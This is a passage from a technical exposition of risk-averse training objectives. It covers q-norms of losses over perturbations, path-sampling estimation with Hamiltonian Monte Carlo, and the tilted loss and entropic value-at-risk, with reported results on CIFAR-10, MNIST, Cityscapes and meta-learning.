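The norm applies to each example separately, so for large $q$ the objective approaches that of standard adversarial training, not the largest loss in the data set. With the four losses split between two images as before, the objective is 0.675 at $q = 1$ and 0.80 at $q = 2$, and it approaches 1.1 as $q$ grows.

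Rota Bulò, Neuhold and Kontschieder (2017), in *Loss Max-Pooling for Semantic Image Segmentation*, had earlier reached the same formula by way of the worst reweighting. They look for the weights that make the weighted sum of the losses as large as possible, subject to

$$\Big(\sum_i w_i^p\Big)^{1/p} \le n^{-1/q}, \qquad \frac1p + \frac1q = 1.$$

The limit on the right is the size of $n$ equal weights, so the worst weights may be uneven but no larger than equal ones by this measure. The largest weighted sum is the q-norm, so minimising the q-norm is another case of distributionally robust optimisation. It limits the overall unevenness of the weights, whereas CVaR caps each weight.

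### How large q has to be

With only four perturbations, $q = 10$ amounts to worst-case training. Real perturbation sets contain far too many possibilities for that. Suppose the loss is $L$ on a region of probability $v$ and zero everywhere else. The norm is then

$$\big(v L^q\big)^{1/q} = L\,v^{1/q}.$$

If the region has a probability $v$ of one in a million, the mean is a millionth of $L$. The norm is 0.1% of $L$ at $q = 2$, 25% at $q = 10$ and 87% at $q = 100$. The norm is half of $L$ when $q = \log_2(1/v)$, which is about 10 for a probability of one in a thousand and about 20 for one in a million.

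This logarithm grows slowly, but adversarial perturbations can be extremely rare. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, one for each colour of each pixel. Suppose that noise raised the loss from zero only if it pushed every one of them in the right direction. Random noise would do this with probability $2^{-3072}$, and even with $q = 1000$ the q-norm would be only 12% of the worst-case loss. Real attacks don't need to get every direction right, but the example shows why an exponent in the hundreds can still be far from the worst case.

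The q-norm can also be used with Gaussian noise, for which the maximum loss can be infinite because the noise is unbounded. For example, if the loss is the distance from the original input, measured in standard deviations of one-dimensional noise, its q-norm is 1.0 at $q = 2$, 2.0 at $q = 10$ and 6.1 at $q = 100$. A larger $q$ gives more weight to the tail of the distribution.

### Why random sampling fails

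One way to estimate the norm is to draw $m$ random perturbations, average the $q$-th powers of their losses and take the $q$-th root. With 500 draws, the chance of hitting the region that makes up one millionth of the perturbations is only 0.05%. If one draw does hit it, the estimate at $q = 10$ is 54% of $L$, more than twice the true value of 25%.

At very large $q$, the estimate approaches the largest loss among the draws. It always lies between $m^{-1/q}$ times that loss and the loss itself, and this factor is 0.994 for 500 draws at $q = 1000$. Increasing $q$ further changes almost nothing, because the estimate depends only on the perturbations in the sample.

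Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is L^2 Physics-Informed Loss Always Suitable for Training Physics-Informed Neural Network?*, faced this problem when training networks to solve partial differential equations. The residual measures how badly the network's function violates the equation at each point in space and time. It corresponds to the loss, and the points correspond to the perturbations. For a class of equations from control theory, Wang and colleagues prove that a small $p$-norm of the residual guarantees a good solution if $p$ is about as large as the number of dimensions. They also construct a case in which the $p$-norm is tiny at low $p$ but the solution's error is arbitrarily large.

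Wang and colleagues tested this on an equation in 100 dimensions, with 100 random points inside the domain and 100 on its boundary at each training step. Training on the squared residual gave an error of 3.47%. The fourth power reduced it to 2.42%, but the eighth power gave 53.55% and the sixteenth 113.24%, which is worse than predicting zero everywhere. When they instead moved the random points towards high residuals with 20 gradient steps, much as PGD does, the error fell to 0.27%.

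They attribute the failure to sampling, because at large $p$ most random points contribute almost nothing to the loss. They estimate that the sampling error of the norm shrinks only as the $2p$-th root of the number of points, so halving it at $p = 10$ would take about a million times as many points.

### Path sampling

Rice and colleagues estimate the norm with path sampling, a technique from statistics and physics that moves gradually from easy samples to rare ones. They define a series of distributions over perturbations, one for each value of $t$ from 0 to $q$:

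$$p_t(\delta) = \frac{L(\delta)^t\,\mu(\delta)}{z(t)}, \qquad z(t) = \mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim\mu}\big[L(\delta)^t\big],$$

where $L(\delta)$ is short for the loss under perturbation $\delta$. At $t = 0$ this is plain random noise. As $t$ grows, the distribution concentrates on perturbations with high losses. The constant $z(t)$ makes the probabilities add up to one, and the q-norm is $z(q)^{1/q}$.

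Computing $z(q)$ directly is as hard as the original problem, but its logarithm has a convenient derivative. The derivative of $L^t$ with respect to $t$ is $L^t \ln L$, and dividing by $z(t)$ turns the average over random noise into an average under $p_t$:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln z(t) = \mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim p_t}\big[\ln L(\delta)\big].$$

Since $z(0) = 1$, integrating from 0 to $q$ and dividing by $q$ gives

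$$\ln \|L\|_q = \frac1q\int_0^q \mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim p_t}\big[\ln L(\delta)\big]\,dt.$$

The logarithm of the norm is thus the average logarithm of the loss along the path from random noise to the concentrated distribution. For the four losses at $q = 2$, the geometric mean of the loss under $p_t$ is 0.36 at the start of the path, 1.19 halfway and 1.83 at the end. Averaging the logarithm of this mean over the path and exponentiating gives 1.03, which matches the norm computed directly.

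The algorithm for one image has four steps.

1. Start from a random perturbation and set $t = 0$.
2. Move to a new perturbation with a sampler that aims at $p_t$, and record its loss.
3. Raise $t$ by $q/(m-1)$ and repeat the second step until there are $m$ losses, the last one at $t = q$.
4. Return the geometric mean of the recorded losses, $(L_1 L_2 \cdots L_m)^{1/m}$.

No step raises a loss to the power $q$, which also avoids numerical overflow. For example, a loss of 18 raised to the power 1,000 has more than 1,200 digits, which is too large for ordinary computer arithmetic. Rota Bulò and colleagues do compute powers, so they divide all the losses by the largest one first, then multiply the result by it.

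For the second step, Rice and colleagues use Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which treats the perturbation as the position of a moving particle. The particle's potential energy is minus the logarithm of the probability, so perturbations with high losses have low potential energy. The sampler gives the particle a random momentum, then simulates its motion for a few short steps. In each step the momentum changes by an amount proportional to $t\,\nabla_\delta \ln L$, half before the perturbation moves and half after. The sampler then accepts the new perturbation with probability $\min(1, e^{-\Delta H})$, where $\Delta H$ is the increase in total energy since the start of the simulation, and otherwise keeps the old one. Exact motion would keep the total energy constant, so this test corrects for the error of the short steps.

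The particle must also stay inside the perturbation set, so the sampler reflects any value that would cross the limit. With a limit of 0.03, a value that would reach 0.034 bounces back to 0.026, and its momentum changes sign. If the sampler instead moved such values back to the limit, as PGD does, perturbations would pile up on the boundary and no longer follow $p_t$.

### Norms of trained models

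Rice and colleagues estimated the q-norms of the loss for three CIFAR-10 models under uniform noise of up to 0.03 per pixel value. Random sampling used 500 draws per image. Path sampling used 50 samples with ten motion steps each, and PGD used 50 steps from each of ten starting points, so all three methods took about 500 steps. The table gives the path-sampling estimates and, in the last column, the loss under PGD.

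| Training | $q=1$ | $q=10$ | $q=100$ | $q=1000$ | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.453 | 0.841 | 2.718 | 4.991 | 18.142 |
| Random noise | 0.405 | 0.546 | 1.490 | 3.140 | 14.240 |
| PGD | 0.733 | 0.734 | 0.743 | 0.796 | 1.411 |

Which model is best depends on $q$. The noise-trained model has a lower norm than the PGD-trained model at $q = 10$, but twice as high a norm at $q = 100$. The norm registers half of a loss confined to about one in a thousand perturbations at $q = 10$, and to about one in $10^{30}$ at $q = 100$. A developer worried about failures on one in a thousand perturbations has little reason to accept the higher average loss of PGD training.

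At $q = 1000$, random sampling gave only 1.216 for the ordinary model, while path sampling gave 4.991. Random sampling also ranked the models wrongly, making the noise-trained model (0.756) look about as robust as the PGD-trained one (0.761), whereas path sampling gave 3.140 and 0.796.

Rice and colleagues treat the higher estimate as the more accurate one. This is reasonable for random sampling, whose estimates are too low on average. Path sampling, however, may overestimate the norm, because it replaces the integral with a finite number of noisy samples. But its estimate is a geometric mean of actual losses, so it can't exceed the true maximum. For the ordinary model, path sampling gives 4.991, far below the average loss of 18.142 that PGD had already found. A norm at $q = 1000$ can be that much lower than the maximum in 3,072 dimensions, but the sampler may also lag behind its target distribution,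 and the results don't separate these two causes.

A second test used geometric changes to the first 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images: flips, rotations of up to 10 degrees, rescaling by up to 10% and crops of up to 4 pixels in each direction. The sampler had no gradients to use, so it proposed random changes to the current transformation and accepted or rejected each one.

| Training and estimator | $q=1$ | $q=10$ | $q=100$ | $q=1000$ | Worst found |
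|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, random sampling | 0.450 | 2.268 | 3.687 | 3.865 | 5.625 |
| Ordinary, path sampling | 0.444 | 2.450 | 4.636 | 4.889 | 5.625 |
| Random transformations, random sampling | 0.191 | 0.800 | 1.246 | 1.300 | 2.021 |
| Random transformations, path sampling | 0.186 | 0.879 | 1.615 | 1.711 | 2.021 |

For the ordinary model at $q = 1000$, path sampling reached 87% of the worst loss and random sampling reached 69%, compared with 28% and 7% in the test with pixel noise. A transformation has only five parameters, so transformations that cause a high loss make up a much larger share of the possibilities. The comparison favours path sampling because both estimators used 500 samples, but path sampling took 20 steps for each. The worst loss also comes from the path sampler's own search, and an independent attack might have found a higher one.

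### Training on the norm

Rice and colleagues trained models on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, to minimise the norm itself. The noise could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. During training, the random estimator used 50 draws per image, and path sampling used 25 samples with two motion steps each. The table gives path-sampling estimates of the resulting norms.

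| Training | $q=1$ | $q=10$ | $q=100$ | $q=1000$ | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.032 | 0.088 | 0.692 | 2.133 | 7.363 |
| $q=10$, random sampling | 0.026 | 0.058 | 0.412 | 1.336 | 3.722 |
| $q=100$, random sampling | 0.025 | 0.055 | 0.388 | 1.261 | 3.492 |
| $q=1000$, random sampling | 0.025 | 0.055 | 0.390 | 1.268 | 3.488 |
| $q=10$, path sampling | 0.031 | 0.075 | 0.467 | 1.307 | 5.012 |
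| $q=100$, path sampling | 0.028 | 0.058 | 0.304 | 0.816 | 2.613 |
| $q=1000$, path sampling | 0.024 | 0.045 | 0.239 | 0.684 | 1.646 |
| PGD | 0.039 | 0.048 | 0.101 | 0.187 | 0.270 |

With random sampling, training at $q = 100$ and at $q = 1000$ gave almost identical models. This is expected because, with 50 draws, both objectives are close to the largest loss among the draws. Path sampling did better at these exponents. At $q = 1000$, the model trained with path sampling had less than half the loss under PGD of the one trained with random sampling, and the lowest average loss in the table.

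PGD training produced lower norms at $q = 100$ and $q = 1000$ than training on those norms directly. At $q = 1000$, the norm was 0.187 for PGD and 0.684 for the model trained on that norm. The q-norm models did better only near the average case, where the best of them had a mean loss of 0.024, compared with 0.039 for PGD. On this evidence, q-norm training gives a better average loss and moderate robustness, but a developer who wants a low norm at a high exponent is better off using PGD.

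At $q = 10$, path sampling gave a worse model than random sampling on every measure except the norm at $q = 1000$, possibly because a good estimate of the norm doesn't always give a good estimate of its gradient. The exact gradient of $\ln\|L\|_q$ is the average of $\nabla_\theta \ln L$ over samples from the end of the path, at $t = q$. If a program holds all the samples fixed and differentiates the geometric mean of their losses, it averages over the whole path instead, including the nearly random samples at the start. It also divides each sample's gradient by its loss, which favours samples with small losses. For the four losses at $q = 2$, the shares from the smallest loss to the largest would be 36%, 26%, 20% and 18%, instead of the correct 4%, 7%, 15% and 74%. The error matters less at large $q$, because most of the path then runs through perturbations with high losses.

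Rice and colleagues also tried to train on CIFAR-10, but this was difficult because a reasonable estimate of the norm needs many samples. With the settings they used to evaluate the models, each image would need about 500 forward and backward passes per training step, roughly 60 times as many as PGD training with seven rounds. The step size and the variance of the random momentum also need careful tuning. They leave open how best to estimate the norm during training.

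### The outer root and small batches

The same norm can combine the losses of different examples, and training then has to estimate it from batches. One option is to drop the outer root and minimise the average of $\ell^q$. Over a fixed data set, the same model minimises both objectives, because taking a root doesn't change how models rank. The batch gradient is also unbiased, because the objective is now an average over examples.

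However, raising the loss to the power $q$ multiplies the gradient of each example by $q\,\ell^{q-1}$, which varies enormously with the loss. At $q = 10$, this factor is 5,120 for a loss of 2.0 and 0.0026 for a loss of 0.4. When all losses halve during training, the factors shrink by a factor of 512, so a learning rate that suited the beginning is much too small later. Wang and colleagues trained on powers without taking the root, and these changes in gradient size may have added to their trouble at the eighth and sixteenth powers.

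Keeping the root makes the gradient more stable, because the weights in a batch then cannot add up to more than one. But it biases the batch estimate of the norm downwards. In the running example, the 2-norms of the six possible batches of two average 0.84, whereas the 2-norm of all four losses is 1.03. With a batch of one, the root undoes the power, so training minimises the mean loss whatever $q$ is.

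The bias arises whenever a curved function, here the root, is applied to an average estimated from a sample. An appendix to *Stochastic Variance Reduced Primal Dual Algorithms for Empirical Composition Optimization* (2019) derives it from the chain rule. The gradient contains one average inside the derivative of the outer function and another outside it, and estimating both from the same small sample doesn't give the right product on average. *Stochastic Composition Optimization of Functions without Lipschitz Continuous Gradient* (2022) addresses this by keeping a separate estimate of the inner average and updating it during training. For the q-norm, that inner average would be the mean of $\ell^q$.

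Rice and colleagues take the root before averaging over images, so dropping it would change what training optimizes. Take the two images again, with losses of 0.1 and 0.2 for the first and 0.4 and 2.0 for the second, at $q = 10$. With the root, the worst perturbations of the two images have about the same weight in the gradient. Without it, the loss of 2.0 has a billion times the weight of the loss of 0.2. Training would then focus on the worst images as well as the worst perturbations, and a mislabeled image could dominate it.

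### Power means of pixels, points and groups

In semantic segmentation, a model labels every pixel of a photograph as road, car, person and so on. Rota Bulò and colleagues took the q-norm of the loss over the pixels of each training crop. This avoids the sampling problem, since one forward pass gives the losses of all of the roughly 300,000 pixels. They also capped the weight of each pixel so that at least a chosen share of the pixels would contribute to the loss.

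They tested the method on Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes in which the six most common classes cover about 90% of the labelled area. The score is the overlap between predicted and true regions, averaged over the classes. With the share set to 25%, the best exponent was about 4.3 and scored 74.64%, compared with 73.13% for the mean loss. An infinite exponent, which with the cap in place gives the CVaR of the worst 25% of pixels, scored 74.54%. The difference from the best exponent was smaller than the variation within a single training run. Changing the share to 10% lowered the score to 74.09%, and changing it to 50% lowered it to 73.44%, so the share mattered more than the exponent.

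In a separate comparison with ordinary batches, the new loss raised the score from 72.55% to 74.17%. On Pascal VOC, a set of general photographs, it raised the score only from 75.74% to 76.01%.

Power weights also arise in work on differential equations, where many methods draw more training points in regions with a large residual. Toscano, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Variational Framework for Residual-Based Adaptivity in Neural PDE Solvers*, show that each such rule corresponds to an objective. Drawing points in proportion to the residual corresponds to the 2-norm if training then takes a step on the residual itself. In practice the methods use the squared residual at the drawn points, which makes the gradient weight proportional to the square of the residual and the effective exponent 3. Toscano and colleagues also encounter the bias from small samples, because they have to estimate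 the constant that normalises the weights. The bias disappears as the number of points grows. To keep the weights from changing too sharply between steps, they average them over time and can mix in some uniform weight.

Other researchers apply powers to whole groups of examples for the sake of fairness. In federated learning, many clients, such as phones, train a shared model without pooling their data. *Fair Resource Allocation in Federated Learning* (2019) proposed an objective called q-FFL, which *Proportional Fairness in Federated Learning* (2022) writes as

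$$\frac{1}{q+1}\sum_k p_k\,F_k^{\,q+1},$$

where $F_k$ is the average loss of client $k$ and $p_k$ is its fixed weight. The exponent is $q+1$, so the average case is $q = 0$ here, and the formula has no outer root. As $q$ grows, training concentrates on the client with the largest loss. *A Fair Federated Learning Framework for Collaborative Network Traffic Prediction* (2025) uses the objective to forecast traffic in communication networks, and advises tuning $q$ for each application.

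*An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning* (2021) gives a more principled reason for using powers. It sets out axioms that a measure of overall harm to several groups should satisfy, and derives from them power means with an exponent of at least 1. The axioms don't fix the exponent, and one could choose different axioms. According to *To Pool or Not To Pool* (2024), other sets of axioms lead just as uniquely to other families of objectives, so choosing an objective amounts to choosing a concept of fairness.

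*pSVM* (2024) also uses a higher power. It raises each example's hinge loss in a support vector machine, a classical type of classifier, to the power $p$. The hinge loss is between 0 and 1 for examples that the model classifies correctly but without enough margin. A higher power makes these losses smaller, so the emphasis moves to the examples on the wrong side of the boundary.

### Choosing q

Robey and colleagues object that the q-norm is too hard to compute efficiently during training and that $q$ has no clear relationship to the robustness of the resulting model. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) repeats the second objection.

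The norm conflates how bad failures are with how common they are. At $q = 10$, a loss of 4.0 on one perturbation in a million and zero on the rest gives a norm of about 1.0, the same as a constant loss of 1.0. The first model fails on one perturbation in a million, while the second gives the correct label a probability of only 37% under every perturbation and may get all of them wrong.

In one direction, though, the norm does limit the failure rate. By Markov's inequality, a standard result in probability,

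$$\Pr\big[L \ge a\big] \le \left(\frac{\|L\|_q}{a}\right)^q.$$

A classifier can misclassify an image only if it gives the correct label a probability of at most one half, which means a loss of at least $\ln 2$, or 0.693. An image with a norm of 0.5 at $q = 10$ therefore has at most a 3.8% chance of misclassification under the random perturbations. The bound is useful only for norms below 0.693, so it gives no limit for an image with a norm of 0.734, the PGD-trained CIFAR-10 model's average at $q = 10$.

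## The tilted loss

The tilted loss replaces the powers in the q-norm with exponentials. Li, Beirami and colleagues (2020), in *Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization*, proposed it as a general training objective for machine learning:

$$R_t = \frac1t \ln\left(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n e^{t\,\ell_i}\right).$$

The formula is much older. Optimisation researchers have used it since the 1970s as a smooth substitute for a maximum. In the study of risk, the same quantity taken over a whole distribution is called entropic risk.

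As $t$ approaches 0, the tilted loss approaches the mean, and for small $t$ it is roughly the mean plus $t/2$ times the variance of the losses. As $t$ grows, it approaches the largest loss from below. The gap is at most $(\ln n)/t$, because the sum of exponentials is at least as large as its largest term. Unlike the exponent of the q-norm, $t$ can also be negative, which moves the tilted loss towards the smallest loss.

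The chain rule gives the gradient weights:

$$w_i = \frac{e^{t\,\ell_i}}{\sum_j e^{t\,\ell_j}} = \frac1n\,e^{t(\ell_i - R_t)}.$$

The examples' weights are proportional to $e^{t\ell}$ and always add up to one. With cross-entropy, $e^{t\ell}$ equals $p^{-t}$, where $p$ is the model's probability for the correct label, so at $t = 1$ an example's weight is inversely proportional to $p$.

| $t$ | Tilted loss | Weights on 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 2.0 |
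|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.36 | 42%, 34%, 23%, 1% |
| 0 | 0.675 | 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% |
| 0.1 | 0.71 | 24%, 24%, 24%, 28% |
| 1 | 1.03 | 10%, 11%, 13%, 66% |
| 10 | 1.86 | 0%, 0%, 0%, 100% (rounded) |

For a class of models that includes linear and logistic regression, Li and colleagues prove that as $t$ increases from zero, the largest loss of the model that minimizes the tilted loss never rises, and its mean loss never falls.

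### Differences instead of ratios

Adding 1 to each of the four losses leaves the tilted weights unchanged, because every exponential grows by the same factor. In the 2-norm, the same change cuts the largest loss's share of the weight from 74% to 45%. Doubling every loss has the same effect on the tilted weights as doubling $t$. At $t = 1$, it raises the weight on the largest loss from 66% to 92%, while the q-norm's shares stay the same.

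The first property is useful in a linear regression from *Mitigating optimistic bias in entropic risk estimation and optimization* (2024). If every data point may move by up to $\varepsilon$, the worst move raises each absolute error by the same amount, $\varepsilon$ times a norm of the coefficients. The tilted loss then rises by that amount too, so the worst-case problem becomes an ordinary tilted loss plus a penalty on large coefficients.

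Because of the second property, training with a fixed $t$ moves closer to average-case training as the model improves. If all four losses fall to a tenth of their size, the weight that $t = 1$ puts on the largest one falls from 66% to 28%.

Rare failures also count differently under the tilted loss than under the q-norm. Suppose again that the loss is $L$ with probability $v$ and zero otherwise. The q-norm multiplies $L$ by $v^{1/q}$, while the tilted loss subtracts about $\ln(1/v)/t$ from it, as long as the result is well above zero. For a probability of one in a million and $t = 10$, the tilted loss subtracts 1.4, so a loss of 2.0 counts as 0.6 and a loss of 18 as 16.6. The q-norm at $q = 10$ reduces each to a quarter of its value.

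The exponential can also grow too fast for its average to be finite. If losses follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, the tilted loss over that distribution is infinite for every $t \ge 1$, while the q-norm is finite for every $q$.

### The worst reweighting, less a penalty

Like CVaR and the q-norm, the tilted loss for positive $t$ is a form of distributionally robust optimisation. Instead of a cap on the weights, it has a penalty for moving away from equal weights. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

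$$R_t = \max_p\left\{\sum_i p_i\,\ell_i - \frac1t\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,u)\right\},\qquad \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,u) = \sum_i p_i\ln(n\,p_i),$$

where $u$ stands for equal weights of $1/n$.

The proof takes two lines. Solving the formula for the gradient weights for the loss gives $\ell_i = R_t + \frac1t\ln(n w_i)$. Putting this into the braces turns them into

$$R_t - \frac1t\sum_i p_i\ln\frac{p_i}{w_i} = R_t - \frac1t\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,w).$$

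A divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two sets of weights agree. The maximum is therefore $R_t$, and the worst reweighting is the set of gradient weights.

At $t = 1$, equal weights give an average loss of 0.675 and no penalty. Putting all the weight on the worst example gives a loss of 2.0 and a penalty of $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$, which leaves 0.61. The tilted weights give an average loss of 1.40 and a penalty of 0.37, which leaves 1.03. When $t$ is negative, the penalty is added instead of subtracted, and the tilted loss is the minimum of this sum over all reweightings.

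*Improved Stochastic Optimization of LogSumExp* (Gladin, Kroshnin and colleagues, 2025) traces this duality to 1902 work by the physicist Josiah Willard Gibbs. The duality also underlies a way of reweighting the adversarial training of language models.

### A limit in place of the penalty

A developer may find it easier to limit how far the weights can diverge from equal weights than to choose how heavily to penalize that divergence. The entropic value-at-risk (EVaR) is the largest weighted average of the losses when the divergence from equal weights is at most $\ln(1/\alpha)$, where $\alpha$ is a tail fraction as in CVaR.

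For any weights within the limit and any $t > 0$, the weighted average is at most $R_t$ plus the penalty, and the penalty is at most $\ln(1/\alpha)/t$. The lowest of these bounds is exact:

$$\mathrm{EVaR}_\alpha = \min_{t>0}\left\{R_t + \frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{t}\right\}.$$

The developer chooses $\alpha$, and the minimisation determines $t$. For the running example at $\alpha = 50\%$, the best $t$ is about 1.45 and the EVaR is 1.67, with 81% of the weight on the largest loss. The CVaR for the same fraction is 1.2. EVaR is never smaller than CVaR at the same $\alpha$, because weights capped at $1/(\alpha n)$ always have a divergence of at most $\ln(1/\alpha)$, so EVaR also allows every reweighting that CVaR allows.

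Choosing $t$ by minimisation removes the drift towards the average, because when all losses halve, the best $t$ doubles and the weights stay the same. However, Li and colleagues show that minimising EVaR over the model's parameters amounts to minimising the tilted loss for some $t$ that depends on $\alpha$, so EVaR produces no models that the tilted loss could not.

EVaR also bounds how often losses are high. Every loss of at least $a$ adds at least $e^{ta}$ to the sum of exponentials, so the share of such losses is at most $e^{t(R_t - a)}$. With $a$ equal to the EVaR and the best $t$, this share is $\alpha$. The bound can be loose. For the share of losses of at least 1.0 in the running example, the best $t$ gives 92%, and the true figure is 25%. For losses that are never negative, Li and colleagues prove the sharper bound

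$$\Pr[\ell\ge a]\le\frac{\mathbb E[e^{t\ell}]-1}{e^{ta}-1},$$

which also holds for negative $t$. It gives 58% here, at a $t$ of about −1.3.

### Bias, curvature and noise

Training on the tilted loss has the same difficulty as training on the q-norm, because the logarithm is outside the average. At $t = 1$, the tilted losses of the six possible batches of two average 0.85, below the true value of 1.03. If training computes the weights within each batch, the loss of 2.0 gets 43% of the total weight on average instead of 66%. Wei, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometry-Aware Efficient Algorithm for Compositional Entropic Risk Minimization*, infer from the results of Levy and colleagues that this approach needs batches of order $1/\varepsilon$ and a total of order $1/\varepsilon^3$ gradients to get within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum on convex problems. Average-case training needs on the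 order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ gradients.

A large $t$ causes trouble even without batches. The curvature of the tilted loss is

$$\nabla^2 R_t = \sum_i w_i\nabla^2\ell_i + t\sum_i w_i\,(g_i-\bar g)(g_i-\bar g)^{\top},$$

where $g_i$ is the gradient of example $i$ and $\bar g$ is the weighted average of the gradients. The second term measures how much the examples disagree about which way to move the parameters, multiplied by $t$. It is a rounded-off version of the kink in the maximum. Li and colleagues prove convergence with a step size proportional to $1/(C_1 + C_2 t)$ for some constants $C_1$ and $C_2$, so at large $t$ the number of steps in their bound grows in proportion to $t$.

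Gradient noise can grow much faster. *Scalable Cox Regression via Grouped Risk Sets and Sharper LogSumExp Rates* (2026) works with the ratio

$$\kappa=\frac{\mathbb E[e^{2t\ell}]}{\big(\mathbb E[e^{t\ell}]\big)^2}.$$

If all individual gradients have the same length, $\kappa$ is the factor by which tilting raises the average squared length of a randomly drawn, correctly weighted gradient. The corresponding factor for CVaR is $1/\alpha$. In the running example, $\kappa$ is 1.9 at $t = 1$ and approaches 4 as $t$ grows. For normally distributed losses with a standard deviation of 1, $\kappa$ equals $e^{t^2}$, which is 2.7 at $t = 1$, 55 at $t = 2$ and about 8,100 at $t = 3$.

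For positive $t$, dropping the logarithm and minimising the average of $e^{t\ell}$ removes the bias without changing which model is best, just as dropping the root of the q-norm does. But the exponentials soon become too large for a computer. Gladin and colleagues show for a similar problem that an exponent of 89 overflows single-precision arithmetic, and at $t = 100$ a loss of 0.89 produces that exponent.

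### A running estimate

Li and colleagues keep the logarithm and store one extra number, a running estimate $\hat R$ of the tilted loss over the whole data set. Each training step goes as follows.

1. Draw a random batch and compute its tilted loss, $R_B$.
2. Update the estimate by averaging the exponentials: $\hat R \leftarrow \frac1t\ln\big((1-\lambda)e^{t\hat R}+\lambda e^{tR_B}\big)$, where $\lambda$ is a fixed share between 0 and 1.
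3. Multiply the gradient of each example in the batch by $e^{t(\ell_i-\hat R)}$.
4. Average these gradients and take a step.

An example is thus compared with the whole data set, not just with the rest of its batch. If $\hat R$ is correct at 1.03, the example with a loss of 2.0 gets a factor of 2.6 in any batch. A batch of easy examples produces a small step, whereas weights computed within the batch would add up to one however easy the examples were.

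The convergence proof uses a second, independent batch to update the estimate, but one batch worked about as well in practice. For strongly convex losses, the proof guarantees that the squared distance to the best model shrinks in proportion to $1/k$ after $k$ steps, but this guarantee is weak because the constant contains $e^{2t(b-a)}$, where $a$ and $b$ are the lowest and highest possible losses. With losses between 0 and 5 and $t = 2$, that factor is about 500 million. Li and colleagues suspect that it overstates the slowdown, because training in one of their applications slowed as $t$ grew, but not exponentially. Across all their applications, training took at most two to three times as long as with the mean loss.

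### Turning the objective back into an average

An extra variable can bring the logarithm inside the average. Wei and colleagues trace the idea to work by Ben-Tal and Teboulle in 1986. In a form that resembles the threshold formula for CVaR, it is

$$R_t=\min_\tau\left\{\tau+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\frac{e^{t(\ell_i-\tau)}-1}{t}\right\}.$$

An exponential replaces the term $\frac1\alpha\max(0,\ell_i-\tau)$ in the CVaR formula. The best $\tau$ is the tilted loss itself. Like the CVaR formula, this one is a plain average, so random batches give unbiased gradients.

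If the threshold $\tau$ is too low, the exponentials become very large. At $t = 1$ in the running example, $\tau = 2$ gives 1.38 and $\tau = 0$ gives 1.80. At $t = 10$, $\tau = 0$ gives about 12 million, while the correct value is 1.86. Ordinary gradient steps on $\tau$ are therefore unstable.

Wei and colleagues replace them with an update that has an exact solution. The new value of $e^{t\tau}$ is a weighted average of the old value and $e^{t\ell}$ for a freshly drawn loss, and the share of the new loss rises with the current $\tau$. This keeps $\tau$ between the lowest and highest possible losses. Two earlier methods are special cases. A share of 100% gives the weights computed within each batch, and a constant share gives a running estimate like that of Li and colleagues. For convex losses, the new method's error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt T$ after $T$ steps, the usual rate for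 average-case training. The method can also store a separate threshold for every example, which a tilted loss over each example's perturbations, used as a baseline by Robey and colleagues, would need.

Gladin and colleagues change the objective instead. They replace the exponential $e^s$ with $\frac1\rho\ln(1+\rho e^s)$, which is close to $e^s$ for small $s$ but grows linearly for large $s$. No example can then have a weight above $1/(\rho n)$, the same cap as in CVaR with a tail fraction of $\rho$. A small $\rho$ keeps the objective close to the tilted loss but makes the gradients noisier. Their error bound after $T$ steps has terms proportional to $1/(\rho\sqrt T)$ and $\rho$. With the best $\rho$, the bound shrinks only as $T^{-1/4}$, so halving it takes 16 times as many steps. *Scalable Cox Regression via Grouped Risk Sets and Sharper LogSumExp Rates* improves the rate to $T^{-1/2}$ for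 smooth convex problems with bounded losses, so halving the bound takes 4 times as many steps.

Gladin and colleagues tested their version on handwritten digits, a quarter of them with wrong labels. The loss for each image was its loss under an attack that was penalised for changing the image, and the tilt then combined these losses over the data set. At $t = 1$, training without the logarithm diverged at a learning rate of 0.001 and needed 0.0001, while the new version could run at 0.01. After 20 passes through the data, the tilted loss was 0.81 without the logarithm and 0.50 with the new version at $\rho = 0.01$. At $t = 5$ the figures were 1.78 and 1.28. These figures measure how well each method minimises the objective. They don't measure how accurately the models classify digits, and with so many wrong labels, a model with a lower tilted loss could easily be no more accurate.

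### Positive tilts for hard tasks, negative tilts for wrong labels

In one meta-learning experiment, Li and colleagues compared the mean, the tilted loss and the maximum. Meta-learning trains a starting point from which a model can learn a new task from a few examples. The tasks were 5,000 sine waves, and the objectives combined the losses of whole tasks. The table gives the errors on new tasks.

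| Objective over tasks | Mean error | Worst 10% of tasks | Worst task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.23 | 5.16 | 19.1 |
| Tilted, $t = 2$ | 1.14 | 4.29 | 13.59 |
| Maximum | 1.25 | 4.85 | 14.31 |

The tilted loss did better than the maximum loss even on the worst task. Li and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of solving a min-max problem with so many tasks, so part of the advantage may come from easier training rather than a better objective.

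Shifting the decision threshold after ordinary training is simpler than using the tilted loss and sometimes almost as good. On an HIV-1 data set with one rare and one common class, the tilted loss with $t = 50$ raised accuracy on the rare class from 82.2% to 91.7% and lowered overall accuracy from 93.4% to 92.4%. Shifting the threshold gave 91.6% on the rare class and 91.7% overall.

Negative tilts help with wrong labels, a problem that the maximum and CVaR make worse. Li and colleagues replaced some of the CIFAR-10 training labels at random and trained with $t = -2$. The last column gives the accuracy of a model trained only on the images whose labels were still correct.

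| Corrupted labels | Mean loss | Tilted, $t = -2$ | Correct labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 77.5% | 79.5% | 82.8% |
| 40% | 71.9% | 76.8% | 82.0% |
| 80% | 28.4% | 45.5% | 79.2% |

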